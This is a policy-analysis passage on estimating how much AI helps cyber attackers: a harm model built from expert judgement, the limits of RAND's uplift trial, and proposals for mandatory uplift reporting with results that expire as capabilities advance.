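Suppose 100 attackers each make two attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the chance of success, the harm rises to $20 million. If it also attracts 50 more attackers and lets each attacker make three attempts, the harm reaches $45 million. A hands-on trial could have measured the doubling, but it wouldn't have tested the extra attackers and attempts, which added $25 million of the $35 million increase.

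The model by Murray and colleagues relies on judgement to estimate how AI affects all four factors. The researchers started with estimates of risk without AI, based on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. For one type of attack, nine security experts then estimated how each factor would change if an AI reached a given score on a benchmark. The experts discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. To cover all nine types of attack, the researchers also used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

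In the model, the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine types of attack. AI did not consistently help low-skilled attackers more than high-skilled ones, or the reverse. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right because the results depend so much on converting benchmark scores into estimates of human behaviour.

Better trials would replace some of this judgement with data, particularly for $P$. They could also let researchers check the conversion by comparing the uplift that the experts predicted from a model's benchmark score with the uplift that people actually got from the model. But the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about chances of success, so even a perfect estimate of $P$ would leave some of the largest uncertainties in place.

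RAND's trial suggests that AI could increase $N$, since help with getting started could persuade more people to attempt an intrusion. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know how many people are deterred by the first steps, which they can't learn from volunteers who have already agreed to try.

### Mandatory reporting and the case against waiting

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require AI developers to report how much uplift their models could provide. They also want cybersecurity assessments to routinely include studies of people working with AI, and they want a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity. Such a database could supply some of the information about real attackers that trials can't.

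A reporting rule should at least state whether people must carry out the task, whether they get a chatbot or an agent, and how small an effect the study must be able to detect. Requiring only a "human uplift study" would be too vague. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids it as a main term partly because the phrase doesn't specify the study's design or what quantity researchers are estimating. Under a vague rule, a company could submit a two-day planning exercise with eight people per group, which would probably be too small to find a significant effect.

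The strongest argument against relying on such studies is that they can be out of date by the time they are published, as RAND's own work shows. RAND published its chatbot trial on 28 May 2026, and Sperisen and colleagues reported the following month that agents able to solve every challenge were already available by that date. Anyone who took the trial's small uplift as a measure of the current danger would have been badly misled.

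More frequent trials would reduce this problem without removing it. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of

$$2^{6/4.7} \approx 2.4$$

in six months, and almost quadruples in the nearly nine months between the start of RAND's trial and its publication. Task length isn't the same as uplift, but a trial's estimate could clearly become outdated before anyone reads it. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly concludes that AI's cyber capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them.

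In biology, quick tests can instead overstate how much AI helps people in practice. Without Active Site's trial, companies and governments would have had little reason to doubt the forecasters, who expected much more uplift than the trial found.

Regulators can use the two kinds of evidence together if they treat a null result as temporary. A finding of large uplift should stay relevant longer, because newer models are unlikely to be much less helpful unless their safeguards improve. A finding of little uplift applies only to the models and tools that participants had. Regulators could let it expire after six months, or as soon as an agent completes the trial's tasks alone. Under that rule, RAND's result could have expired before publication.
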